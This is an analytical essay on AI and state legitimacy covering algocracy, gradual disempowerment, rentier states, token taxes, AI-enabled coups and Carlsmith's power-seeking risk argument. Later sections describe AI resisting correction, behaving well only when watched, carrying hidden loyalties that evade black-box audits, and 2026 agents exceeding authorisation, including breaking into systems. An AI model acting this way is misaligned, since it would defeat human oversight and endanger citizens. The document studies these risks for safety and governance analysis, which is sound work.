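Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies. Opacity makes a government illegitimate only if it leads to further violations of the public's rights and of rulers' duties to the public. Algorithms don't seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense. Philosophers' standards of legitimacy for human rulers therefore have less force against algorithmic ones, and anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs a new argument.

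Volkov is surely right that opacity isn't always wrong. An English jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and few people consider the verdict illegitimate because of that. But a tax inspector owes the taxpayer an explanation of a bill, and if he refuses to give one, he may be hiding a mistake or a bribe. If a program can't explain the bill, the program itself isn't neglecting a duty.

But somebody decided to use the program, so the tax authority still owes the taxpayer an explanation. Albania's Constitutional Court similarly held that responsibility stays with the body that legally holds the power. At levels 1 to 3, an opaque system can still make a government illegitimate, because it stops officials from giving citizens the explanations they owe them.

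At level 4 there may be nobody left who can give the taxpayer an answer or change the decision, and it would be strange to count this in the system's favour. A pension formula could be simple enough for every pensioner to check, but if nobody could alter the system running it, citizens who wanted to retire earlier would have no way to bring that about. Such rule is more plausibly illegitimate because citizens can't change it than because they can't understand it.

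### Can voters take the power back?

If voters elect a party that promises to follow an AI's budget, they delegate a power that they can take back at the next election. Many countries similarly let a central bank set interest rates under a mandate that parliament can change. There are good reasons to oppose such a party, but a fair election would give its policy about as much legitimacy as any other risky policy.

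If no later vote can undo the handover, today's majority also decides for future voters, including people not yet born. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that was the reason for letting him choose. An electorate that permanently gave up its power to govern would be doing something similar. IE University's question didn't mention whether voters could take the seats back, so the 51 per cent can't be counted as support for a permanent handover.

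The law can allow a government to take decisions back from AI, but in practice the government also needs people who can still do the work. Poland dropped its job centre system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the legal basis, and the clerks were still there to carry on without it. A government also needs people who are willing to object. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with and resist one another, and software that replaced them would remove this protection.

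Parliament could put an end date on any law that gives AI power over the budget, so that it lapses unless members vote to renew it. Members would have little choice but to renew it if nobody in the finance ministry could still write a budget. To guard against this, the ministry could have its staff prepare one department's budget every year without the AI. If they couldn't, the handover would already have reached level 4, even if voters had approved only a trial.

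## Would governments still answer to citizens they no longer need?

Citizens have some influence over their government even between elections, because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this influence without anyone planning it, even if voters never choose rule by AI and no machine seizes power. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in all three.

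### What a state gets from its citizens

People influence a state by voting and protesting, but also by being necessary to it. A government funded by income tax has a reason to run good schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If it wants a motivated army, it has a reason to give soldiers something worth defending. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that such needs helped to make states more responsive. Dictators depend on people too, because secret police officers can refuse an order or do nothing to stop a coup.

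AI could replace much of what governments need from citizens. Taxes on AI companies' profits could replace taxes on wages, software could do the work of clerks, and surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could do some of the work of police and soldiers. Governments would have reasons to accept the change. A state that kept people in these jobs might fall behind its rivals, and software that its owners control doesn't take bribes or build a political following. Once a state depends less on its citizens, it can ignore them with less risk. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it would then respond to them less, even if elections continued.

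Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 50 of them from taxes on wages. If half the workers stop work for a year and pay no wage tax, the government loses 25 units and will probably negotiate. Now suppose AI does most of the work and wage taxes bring in only 10 units. The same stoppage costs the government 5 units, which it could borrow. Rich democracies today are close to the first case. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, taxes on personal income and social security contributions bring in roughly half of its members' tax revenue.

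Strikers get only part of their power from the taxes they pay. A few hundred engineers who run an electricity grid pay a tiny share of the country's taxes, but a government would notice their strike within hours. They would lose that power only if AI could do their particular jobs.

Elections can make a government answer to people it doesn't otherwise need. Most pensioners no longer work and they don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Many democracies have also stopped conscripting young men, as the United States did in 1973, without taking away anyone's vote. But an election removes a government only if officials, judges and soldiers refuse to serve a loser who stays in office, and there might be nobody to refuse if machines did those jobs.

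Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome and a severe one. In the mild one, the state may look excellent, with less crime and better services, but votes and protests have less and less effect on what it does. In the severe one, the state treats people as a nuisance, and they struggle to keep basic freedoms under laws that only AI can interpret. Both outcomes are speculative, because no state has yet replaced its people on anything like this scale.

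### How the changes reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread damage as easily as they can correct it. If companies replace workers, a democratic parliament can tax the companies, and newspapers and unions can push it to act if it is slow. But companies can also use their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades with smoking.

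The public could lose power without anyone wanting that to happen. Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI. It becomes richer and can spend more on lobbying against limits on driverless lorries. The drivers' union loses members and has less to spend on lobbying for them. People get more of their news and advice from AI systems, and more of them come to see the change as normal. A government that wants growth then relaxes the rules, and other haulage companies have to do the same as the first or lose their customers.

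A remedy in one area can also cause trouble in another. If the state pays the drivers an income, it solves their immediate problem but makes them dependent on a state they used to fund. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. The drivers' welfare would rest entirely on the government's goodwill at a time when the government had fewer reasons to help them.

This is also why making each AI system do what its users want would not be enough. The haulage company's AI cuts costs, the lobbyist's AI writes accurate submissions, and the finance ministry's AI correctly advises that profits are a more reliable tax base than wages. All three systems work as intended, but drivers still end up with less influence.

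Better AI could help, though. An honest assistant could warn the drivers early and help them organise, and Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. But the haulage company may already know the overall trend is bad. It still can't afford to keep its drivers if its competitors don't keep theirs, so it needs an enforceable agreement more than advice.

### When deliberation looks like a cost

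*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen inside a ministry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In Sahoo's scenario, such systems select the information that officials see and favour whatever attracts attention.

A flooded town gets the minister's attention before a slow decline in groundwater does, even if the groundwater matters more. The flood needs a response today, and a committee that wants three weeks looks like an obstacle, so the ministry lets the AI allocate the money. The hydrologists who were studying groundwater move to emergency work or resign. After several such crises, the ministry has few people who could challenge the AI's allocation, so it makes sense to delegate even more. Officials still approve budgets,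 but they can no longer judge them. The AI also keeps allocating money by the values its designers gave it, although the public's values may have changed since.

Sahoo simulated this process. Without safeguards, human capacity fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. With common safeguards, such as registers through which people can contest decisions, it took 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on his mechanisms working as he describes, and they aren't forecasts for any real government.

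Institutions do sometimes treat deliberation as a burden, even without AI. In December 2025 the British government proposed removing juries from many criminal trials in England and Wales, largely because of a backlog of nearly 80,000 cases. Lawyers and some of the government's own MPs objected. Slow procedures often survive because people who benefit from them fight to keep them, and Sahoo gives this little weight.

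He proposes deliberate inefficiency. Some important decisions would require human deliberation even if AI could make them better, because people lose the skill if they don't use it. Bodies that work on long-term problems would have budgets that governments couldn't divert to crises. This would waste money in some years, and a government looking for savings would find these measures easy to cut.

### Do states that live on oil ignore their citizens?

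Some governments already rely largely on payments from abroad, usually for oil, rather than on taxes from their people. Political scientists call these countries "rentier states". Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence of what happens when a government needs its citizens less.

The best-known statistical test is Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which covers 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross examined whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, five years later. He controlled for income, earlier level of democracy, the Muslim share of the population and other factors. Oil dependence at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, perhaps because farming employs more people and less of the money goes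 directly to the state.

Ross also tested why oil might harm democracy. If the reason is that governments don't have to tax, adding taxes to the calculation should shrink oil's apparent effect. It did, by 17 per cent. In similar tests, government spending, which can buy off opponents, accounted for about 7 per cent of the effect, and military spending for about 6 per cent. These tests are crude, but they suggest that freedom from taxation explains only part of the pattern. John Waterbury, a scholar of the Middle East whom Ross cites, doubted even that, having found that heavy taxes in the region had led to revolts but hardly ever to demands for democracy.

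Haber and Menaldo challenged the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparing them can't show what oil did. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil. The countries generally did not become less democratic as their reliance on resources grew, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

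Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit. If they are right, who collects the profits from AI matters a great deal. A country that rents its AI from abroad might lose its wage taxes without gaining a replacement, and its government would have to keep asking citizens for money.

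In a later review, *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner acknowledge that most published studies find that oil harms democracy, but they also point to credible studies that find no effect. They conclude that any effect is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Elsewhere, oil may even have helped new democracies survive. Mexico and Indonesia were both major oil producers when they became democratic, and oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner think a country's institutions and the groups its rulers rely on largely determine how oil affects its politics.

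Norway is the usual counterexample. It adopted its constitution in 1814 and gave all adults the vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found oil in the North Sea. Ross noted that large discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. In his model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a poor country of 20 million people by 0.93 points, but lowers the score of a country with ten times the income per head by only 0.16. The countries that lead in AI are mostly richer still, and many were democracies long before they had AI.

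But Norway's government continued to need its citizens. Fuel exports were about 13 per cent of the economy in 1995, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait, and the government kept taxing wages and conscripting soldiers. Norway's example therefore doesn't show how a democracy would behave if it needed its people for almost nothing.

Even the most oil-dependent governments need some people. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money in 1978, but strikes by oil workers that autumn cut production sharply. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and his regime fell. Oil had made the Shah less dependent on taxpayers, but he still needed oil workers and soldiers. An AI-run state might need neither, though there is no data on such a state.

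Oil money seems to help some unaccountable rulers stay in power, but it doesn't reliably turn established democracies into dictatorships. The evidence from oil is therefore weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. However, AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens than oil has.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences accuses Kulveit and colleagues of leaving out most of politics. He says the feedback loops they describe only make the danger worse. Real societies also have feedback that works against a change. For example, layoffs make people angry, angry people join unions or vote for a party that promises limits on AI, and those limits reduce layoffs.

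Jedlička gives several examples of workers resisting new technology. Textile workers in England broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He imagines a future conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

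He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter rules on AI and more generous welfare states than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the technology, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues had considered such differences, but feared that countries that held back would become weaker than those that didn't. That may be true of military power, but many small countries have long lived beside much stronger ones without copying their politics.

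If enough people believe that AI will make them powerless, they may stop it before it does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which society reacts to the expected arrival of advanced AI strongly enough to redirect the technology.

His criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length and propose ways for people to keep their influence. They consider revolt only briefly, suggesting that a state with advanced AI could detect and stop unrest before it spread. He and they disagree mainly about whether resistance would still work.

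Jedlička's examples don't settle this. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. The Hollywood writers won because the studios needed scripts. If a studio could get acceptable scripts from AI, it could let the writers stay on strike indefinitely.

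If strikes and refusals to serve lost their force, resistance would need some other way to impose costs. People could try several:

- They could block something that AI still needs, such as land, electricity or planning permission for data centres. This works only while the police are unwilling or unable to clear the site.
- They could win over the few people whom the system can't do without, for example the engineers who maintain it. A few hundred engineers can organise more easily than millions of workers, but a government can also pay or threaten them more easily.
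- They could find powerful allies, such as a rival company, a regional government or a foreign state. These allies would have aims of their own.
- They could go to court, provided that judges were still independent and somebody would enforce the judgment.

All of these would be easier while the state still needed its citizens. In the earlier illustration, a strike by half the workers costs the government 25 units before the change and 5 afterwards. Unfortunately, people are likely to be less worried about AI before the change, when they have more leverage.

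Jedlička makes a smooth and unopposed decline in citizens' influence look much less likely, especially in the early years, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win. He accepts that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

### Taxing AI

If AI replaces workers, governments will need another source of revenue, whatever one thinks about democracy. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI and public finance, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of the economy:

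(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable labour responds to the tax. When ε is 1, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5 per cent of economic output if workers receive 60 per cent of all income, as they roughly do in the United States, and at most about 9 per cent if workers receive 10 per cent.

Irwin and colleagues propose studying a "token tax". Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and suppliers commonly charge by the token. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. Greece could therefore tax its residents' AI use even if the data centre was in Texas.

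Someone would have to check the count, because a company could report fewer tokens than it sold. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud provider running the model check the company's figures against its own records. If that failed, the tax would be a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. They admit that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two methods. A business could also run a freely available model on its own computers, leaving no sale to tax. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed its internet companies.

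The proposal would also exempt AI that one business buys from another, to avoid discouraging investment. This exemption seems to cover much of the AI that replaces workers. For example, a bank that bought software to do its accountants' jobs would apparently pay no token tax on it.

More basically, the tax would raise money without giving citizens back their leverage. Irwin and colleagues warn that a state living on AI revenue would lose its incentive to look after its people, and a successful token tax would be a source of that revenue. Suppose the government pays an unemployed woman 1,000 a month and gets 100 back in taxes on what she buys. It would lose 100 a month if she stopped buying things in protest, but would save 1,000 in payments if it stopped supporting her.

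Alaska gives some idea of how such payments work in practice. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half. Two years later voters elected a candidate who had promised to restore it in full. Alaskans could thus punish a governor even though they paid no state income tax, but federal courts also protected their elections.

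Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI, partly to pay for keeping people in important roles, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They regard such measures mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the harder companies and governments will try to get around it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Stopgaps may still be worth having if they keep officials and voters in a position to adopt something better.

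### What governments could measure now

Kulveit and colleagues want regular measurements of human influence. Several are possible with data that governments or researchers already collect:

- **Revenue from labour.** Statistical offices can track the share of public revenue that comes from wages. It also falls when a population ages or a government raises sales taxes, so they would have to separate those causes from AI.
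- **Public employment.** Governments employ nearly one worker in five in OECD countries. The total matters less than how many police officers, soldiers and officials would have to cooperate for an unlawful order to take effect.
- **Responsiveness to voters.** Researchers can compare what the public wants with what the government does. Gilens and Page (2014) did this for 1,779 policy questions in American surveys from 1981 to 2002. The views of average citizens had almost no independent effect once they took account of rich people and interest groups. Critics replied that rich and average Americans usually wanted the same thing, so average citizens often got their way regardless.
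- **Complexity of laws.** If laws become longer and harder to read, citizens will find it harder to use them without AI. Lawyers managed to write unreadable laws before AI, so the trend matters more than the level.

The American figures show why researchers need a baseline. If they first measured responsiveness in 2035 and found it low, they might blame AI, even though responsiveness was already low in 1990.

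Researchers could also use these measurements to test the argument. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that become less dependent on wages should later pay less attention to voters than similar governments that still depend on them. If those governments still follow public opinion as closely as before, the argument is probably wrong. The test could take a long time, since political scientists have decades of data on oil and still disagree about how it affects democracy.

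## Could AI, or a few people commanding it, seize the state?

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone plotting it, but a state that no longer depends on its citizens would also be easier to seize. Seizing a state is hard today because the person giving the orders needs many others to carry them out. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Its members voted to overturn the declaration within three hours, and he withdrew it before dawn. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office the following April, gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

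Machines that obeyed the president without hesitation might have cleared the building before the vote. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy. The scenario is speculative, because it assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and no known coup has depended on AI. But the AI would not need aims of its own, because it would be following the orders of the people attempting the coup.

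### Why a coup needs cooperation

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers overthrow the government by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the courts, legislators and officials who could restrain him, often over many years, as happened in Venezuela. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, partly because each soldier expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution. Davidson thinks these countries are less well protected against executive coups.

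A simplified example shows how much the need for cooperation can protect against a seizure of power. Suppose a president who has lost an election can stay in office only if 20 units, such as army brigades, police forces and election offices, all comply. If each unit decides independently and has an 80 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all 20 comply is about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰). If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of the units, only five can still refuse, and the chance rises to about 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

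Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance of success with 20 human units | Chance with 15 replaced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 33% |
| Each human unit complies with probability 0.95 | 36% | 77% |
| Each human unit complies with probability 0.5 | One in a million | 3% |
| Any 16 of the 20 units are enough | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Half the time the coup looks like winning and each human unit complies with probability 0.98; otherwise 0.62 | 33% | 50% |
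| The AI units share one model, which obeys with probability 0.8 | 1% | 26% |

Military units in a real crisis don't decide independently, because nobody wants to end up on the losing side. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson discussed on the AXRP podcast, argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to succeed. In Spain in 1981, rebels held the parliament at gunpoint while much of the army waited to see what would happen. The coup collapsed after the king appeared on television and told commanders to defend the constitution. When units follow one another, plotters already have a fair chance without AI, so replacing people with AI improves their chances less than it would if units decided independently.

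Davidson suggests that plotters could seize the state if a tenth of its military AI were secretly loyal to them, provided the rest did nothing in a crisis.

AI could also make a coup harder. In the illustration, the chance that all 15 of the replaced units would have obeyed an illegal order was about 3.5 per cent. If the chance that the shared model obeys is lower than that, the president is less likely to succeed than he was with 20 human units. If the model is as likely to obey as a single human unit, it still helps him, because he needs one agreement instead of 15.

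### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Forethought's report describes three developments that would let a small group do without other people's cooperation: an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

A leader might legally obtain an AI workforce that is openly loyal to him. A head of state who commands the armed forces has an ordinary reason to ask that military AI follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers because tensions with a rival power are rising. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which takes priority if he gives an illegal order.

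Openly loyal AI could also help with an executive coup without soldiers or robots. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. With enough AI tax inspectors, a president could order an audit of everyone who donates to the opposition, and each audit might be lawful. A human inspector who saw the pattern could refuse, or tell a journalist.

AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the institution using it while working for somebody else. Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies the most likely to arrange this. If AI takes over the work of developing new models, an executive could have a loyalty hidden in one generation of models, which could then pass it on to later generations, including systems that the army buys.

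Davidson told AXRP that a company would face serious obstacles to building secret loyalties into military AI. Models are still too unreliable to hide such loyalties well, and a better test might expose them years later. Armies also use many different systems, and their security staff already worry about foreign sabotage. Secrecy would not be an obstacle for a president who openly demanded loyal machines.

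Exclusive access matters because opponents could otherwise use AI of similar quality to resist. If the president's lawyers and the opposition's lawyers have the same AI, neither side gains much. Forethought expects that rising costs will reduce the number of leading developers, and that a government might reduce it further by centralising research. Within each developer, fewer people might see the newest models once AI can do the researchers' jobs. Executives or officials could then have much better AI than anyone else knows about.

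These developments would reinforce one another. An executive whose AI staff answered only to him would have fewer human colleagues to notice a hidden loyalty in the AI. A system with a hidden loyalty could give its owner's rivals slightly worse advice, leaving the owner with the only reliable version.

### The argument that AI could take power for itself

In a coup, the AI does what the plotters want, but a misaligned and sufficiently capable AI could also take power against the wishes of everyone who built or bought it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks this possibility into six premises about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or political strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they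 understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but which still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
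| 4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5.4 per cent after premise 5 is the relevant result for political control, because premise 6 is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for each premise in the report.

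Premise 1 is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Premise 2 is based on the idea that systems that can plan are useful. For example, a company would rather have an AI that runs a project than one that answers questions about it. Carlsmith's main doubt is that collections of specialised tools, none of which plans strategically, might handle most tasks.

The next step in the argument is that AI could have a reason to seek power even without hatred or ambition. For example, a health ministry might tell an AI agent to shorten hospital waiting lists. The agent might learn to minimize the number of names on the list, which it could do by removing patients who still need treatment. An official who discovered this would want to correct the agent or switch it off, so avoiding correction would help the agent reach its goal. A bigger budget or control of the patient records would also help. Power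 is useful for so many goals that systems with very different aims could all have a reason to seek it.

People also benefit from power, yet few try to rule the world. Most have no chance of succeeding, and many care about others or would hate the job. An AI might likewise have a mixture of motives that kept it from seeking control. But developers can't count on this, because a poorly understood mixture could just as easily include dangerous motives.

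Premise 3 is about whether developers can prevent the problem. They select systems that behave well in tests, but they don't directly choose or see the goals that produce the behaviour. A system that behaved well only because it was being watched would pass the tests. Developers normally learn from failures and try again, but they couldn't after a failure that took away their control. But they may learn enough from weaker systems to avoid such a failure. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of only 40 per cent, partly because successful deception is a rather specific behaviour and developers will be looking for it. He also thought training might remove much of the tendency to seek power.

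Carlsmith gave premise 4 a probability of 65 per cent. He expected smaller accidents to give warning, but he thought some developers would be less careful than others and competition would push the rest to take similar risks. The premise's threshold of $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Premise 5 requires much more than an expensive disaster. Countries such as the United States built fewer reactors after nuclear accidents, and most of the world has avoided cloning people. Governments might likewise respond to a serious AI failure by banning similar systems. Carlsmith thought this response could fail if AI improved too quickly, or if safe systems cost so much more that careful users lost to careless ones. A misaligned system could also behave well for years after its release and seek power only once people were unlikely to correct it.

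The argument becomes stronger if its deadline moves from 2070 to 2100. As computing gets cheaper and methods spread, more companies and governments could build powerful AI, and a single careless one might be enough to let a misaligned system take over. But others would also have powerful AI, and could use it to detect or stop such a system.

### Does multiplying the probabilities mislead?

A long list of premises can make the final figure too low. People hesitate to call anything 95 per cent certain, and multiplying the probabilities compounds their caution. Six premises at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, while six at 80 per cent give only 26. Each premise should also be judged as if the earlier ones were true, which is hard to do fully. For example, if safe systems did prove much harder to build, later failures would be more likely, and somebody who forgot this would set the probability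 of premise 4 too low. Finally, the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises were false, so Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound.

In an online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader said that a 5 per cent chance of disaster means being 95 per cent sure that there won't be one, which seemed far too confident. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the framing. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for disaster to occur, but one could also ask what must go right for humanity to be safe. The choice can determine the answer. Someone who lists three things that must all go wrong, and gives each a 50 per cent chance, will put the risk at 12.5 per cent. If she instead lists three things that must all go right, at the same odds, she will put it at 87.5 per cent.

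Leaving an argument whole can mislead in the other direction, because readers of a good story can overlook how many things have to happen. A reader who finds an AI takeover 30 per cent likely might, when asked about six steps separately, give each a 60 per cent chance. Multiplied together, those chances come to less than 5 per cent, and she would have to decide which of her answers to change. Carlsmith defended breaking the argument into steps for this reason. He also had a general doubt about his conclusion, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and he admitted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

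He tried to check his figure by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent, close to the original 5 per cent. But he had already thought at length about the six-premise version, so this was hardly an independent check. When he tried low and high values for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. That range is a better summary of what he knew than 5 per cent, and it includes his later estimate.

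Carlsmith's figure also leaves out coups by people using AI, so it isn't the total chance that AI will end democratic government. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against multiplying the same set of probabilities for every kind of AI catastrophe. For instance, people can do severe harm by misusing systems that have little autonomy, and a formula that required autonomy would miss this. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that evidence for one step in a pathway doesn't automatically support the other steps.

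### What has happened so far

That warning applies to the evidence from 2026, when AI developers disclosed several incidents in which their agents had done things they weren't authorised to do, including breaking into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents show that capable agents can exceed the limits their developers intended, and that developers don't always notice at once. They make premises 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument harder to dismiss. But the agents were carrying out tasks and tests, and nothing made public suggests that they were trying to gain political power. The incidents also don't show that people would be unable to regain control of a more ambitious system.

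The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before the most serious of these disclosures, defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause this, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring, whoever the model serves.

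Evidence about people using AI to gain power is more mundane. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems in use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including number-plate readers and facial recognition vans. They found features that make authoritarian practices easier in both democracies and autocracies. For example, governments combined administrative data for police use, and some staff ignored safeguards meant to keep people in charge. None of this amounts to a coup, but these existing systems would be useful to a leader attempting one.

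### Who would hold power afterwards?

After a successful AI-enabled coup, the person or small group in power could still overrule the AI (level 3), but nobody else could (level 4). If misaligned AI took power, everyone would be at level 4. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, points out that AI gaining power and humans losing it are separate events, so an argument for the first doesn't establish the second. Bales also notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control would differ from the loss of democratic control. Citizens who had already lost their say to a dictator would lose less if his AI then overthrew him, although the AI might treat them worse.

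A human ruler at least has human needs, so people might be able to bargain with him, and he grows old. AI could weaken these limits. According to Forethought, coup leaders might replace even their closest allies with loyal machines and have AI keep pursuing their goals far into the future.

Both routes need very capable AI, institutions that give it important work, and checks too weak to stop it. But a coup leader needs AI that does what he wants, whereas the AI in Carlsmith's argument pursues aims that nobody intended. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably therefore reduces the danger of misaligned AI, but it could make a coup easier unless it also settles whose instructions the AI should follow.

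A coup could lead to rule by misaligned AI if the plotters wrongly trusted their AI to be loyal. They would have to put AI in charge of the army and police quickly, and an AI that only appeared loyal could let them win before taking power itself. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, hoped this danger would deter company executives, who already have comfortable lives and might think even a 5 per cent chance that the AI had its own agenda was too high. Davidson replied that a company ready to sell its AI widely would already have accepted much of that risk, but he agreed that executives who feared misalignment might hesitate to rush their systems into the army.

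Fear of misaligned AI could also make a coup easier. A government that believed private companies were about to lose control of their systems might merge the companies into one secure national project. This could prevent a careless release, but it would give a few officials exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought advises against such centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

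### Safeguards and their limits

Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers, so that no single company can plant a hidden loyalty in all of it. How much this helps depends on how much of the army's AI plotters would need to control. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of having planted a hidden loyalty, independently of the others. If the army relies on one supplier, the chance that its AI is compromised is 5 per cent. With three suppliers, the chance that all are compromised falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14 per cent. Three suppliers are therefore safer only if the two honest ones can stop the third. If their systems do nothing during a crisis, as in Davidson's example, the third supplier's AI might be enough to seize power.

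Using several suppliers can also make it unclear who is responsible. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems spread accountability among so many parties that abuses could become entrenched. They also found that centralised systems run by the executive, especially in security and the military, often escaped formal oversight. A government with several suppliers would still need one body with the right to inspect them all.

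Auditors could check a model for hidden loyalties before a government uses it. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only use the model as a customer would, without seeing its internal workings or training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that narrowly targeted loyalties can escape audits that examine only a model's responses. Auditors therefore need access that companies may not want to give. They may also have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, and its senior executives could try to control what the auditors see.

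Rules for how governments use AI could prevent leaders from obtaining AI that is openly loyal to them. Forethought proposes that government AI follow the law and serve no party's interests, and that no individual be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Important military orders would need approval from several senior officials. A president determined to take power could try to abolish these rules, but he would have to do it in public, against people who benefit from them. Forethought also expects that many potential plotters would act only if an easy chance arose, so rules that remove such chances could help even if they wouldn't stop the most determined leader.

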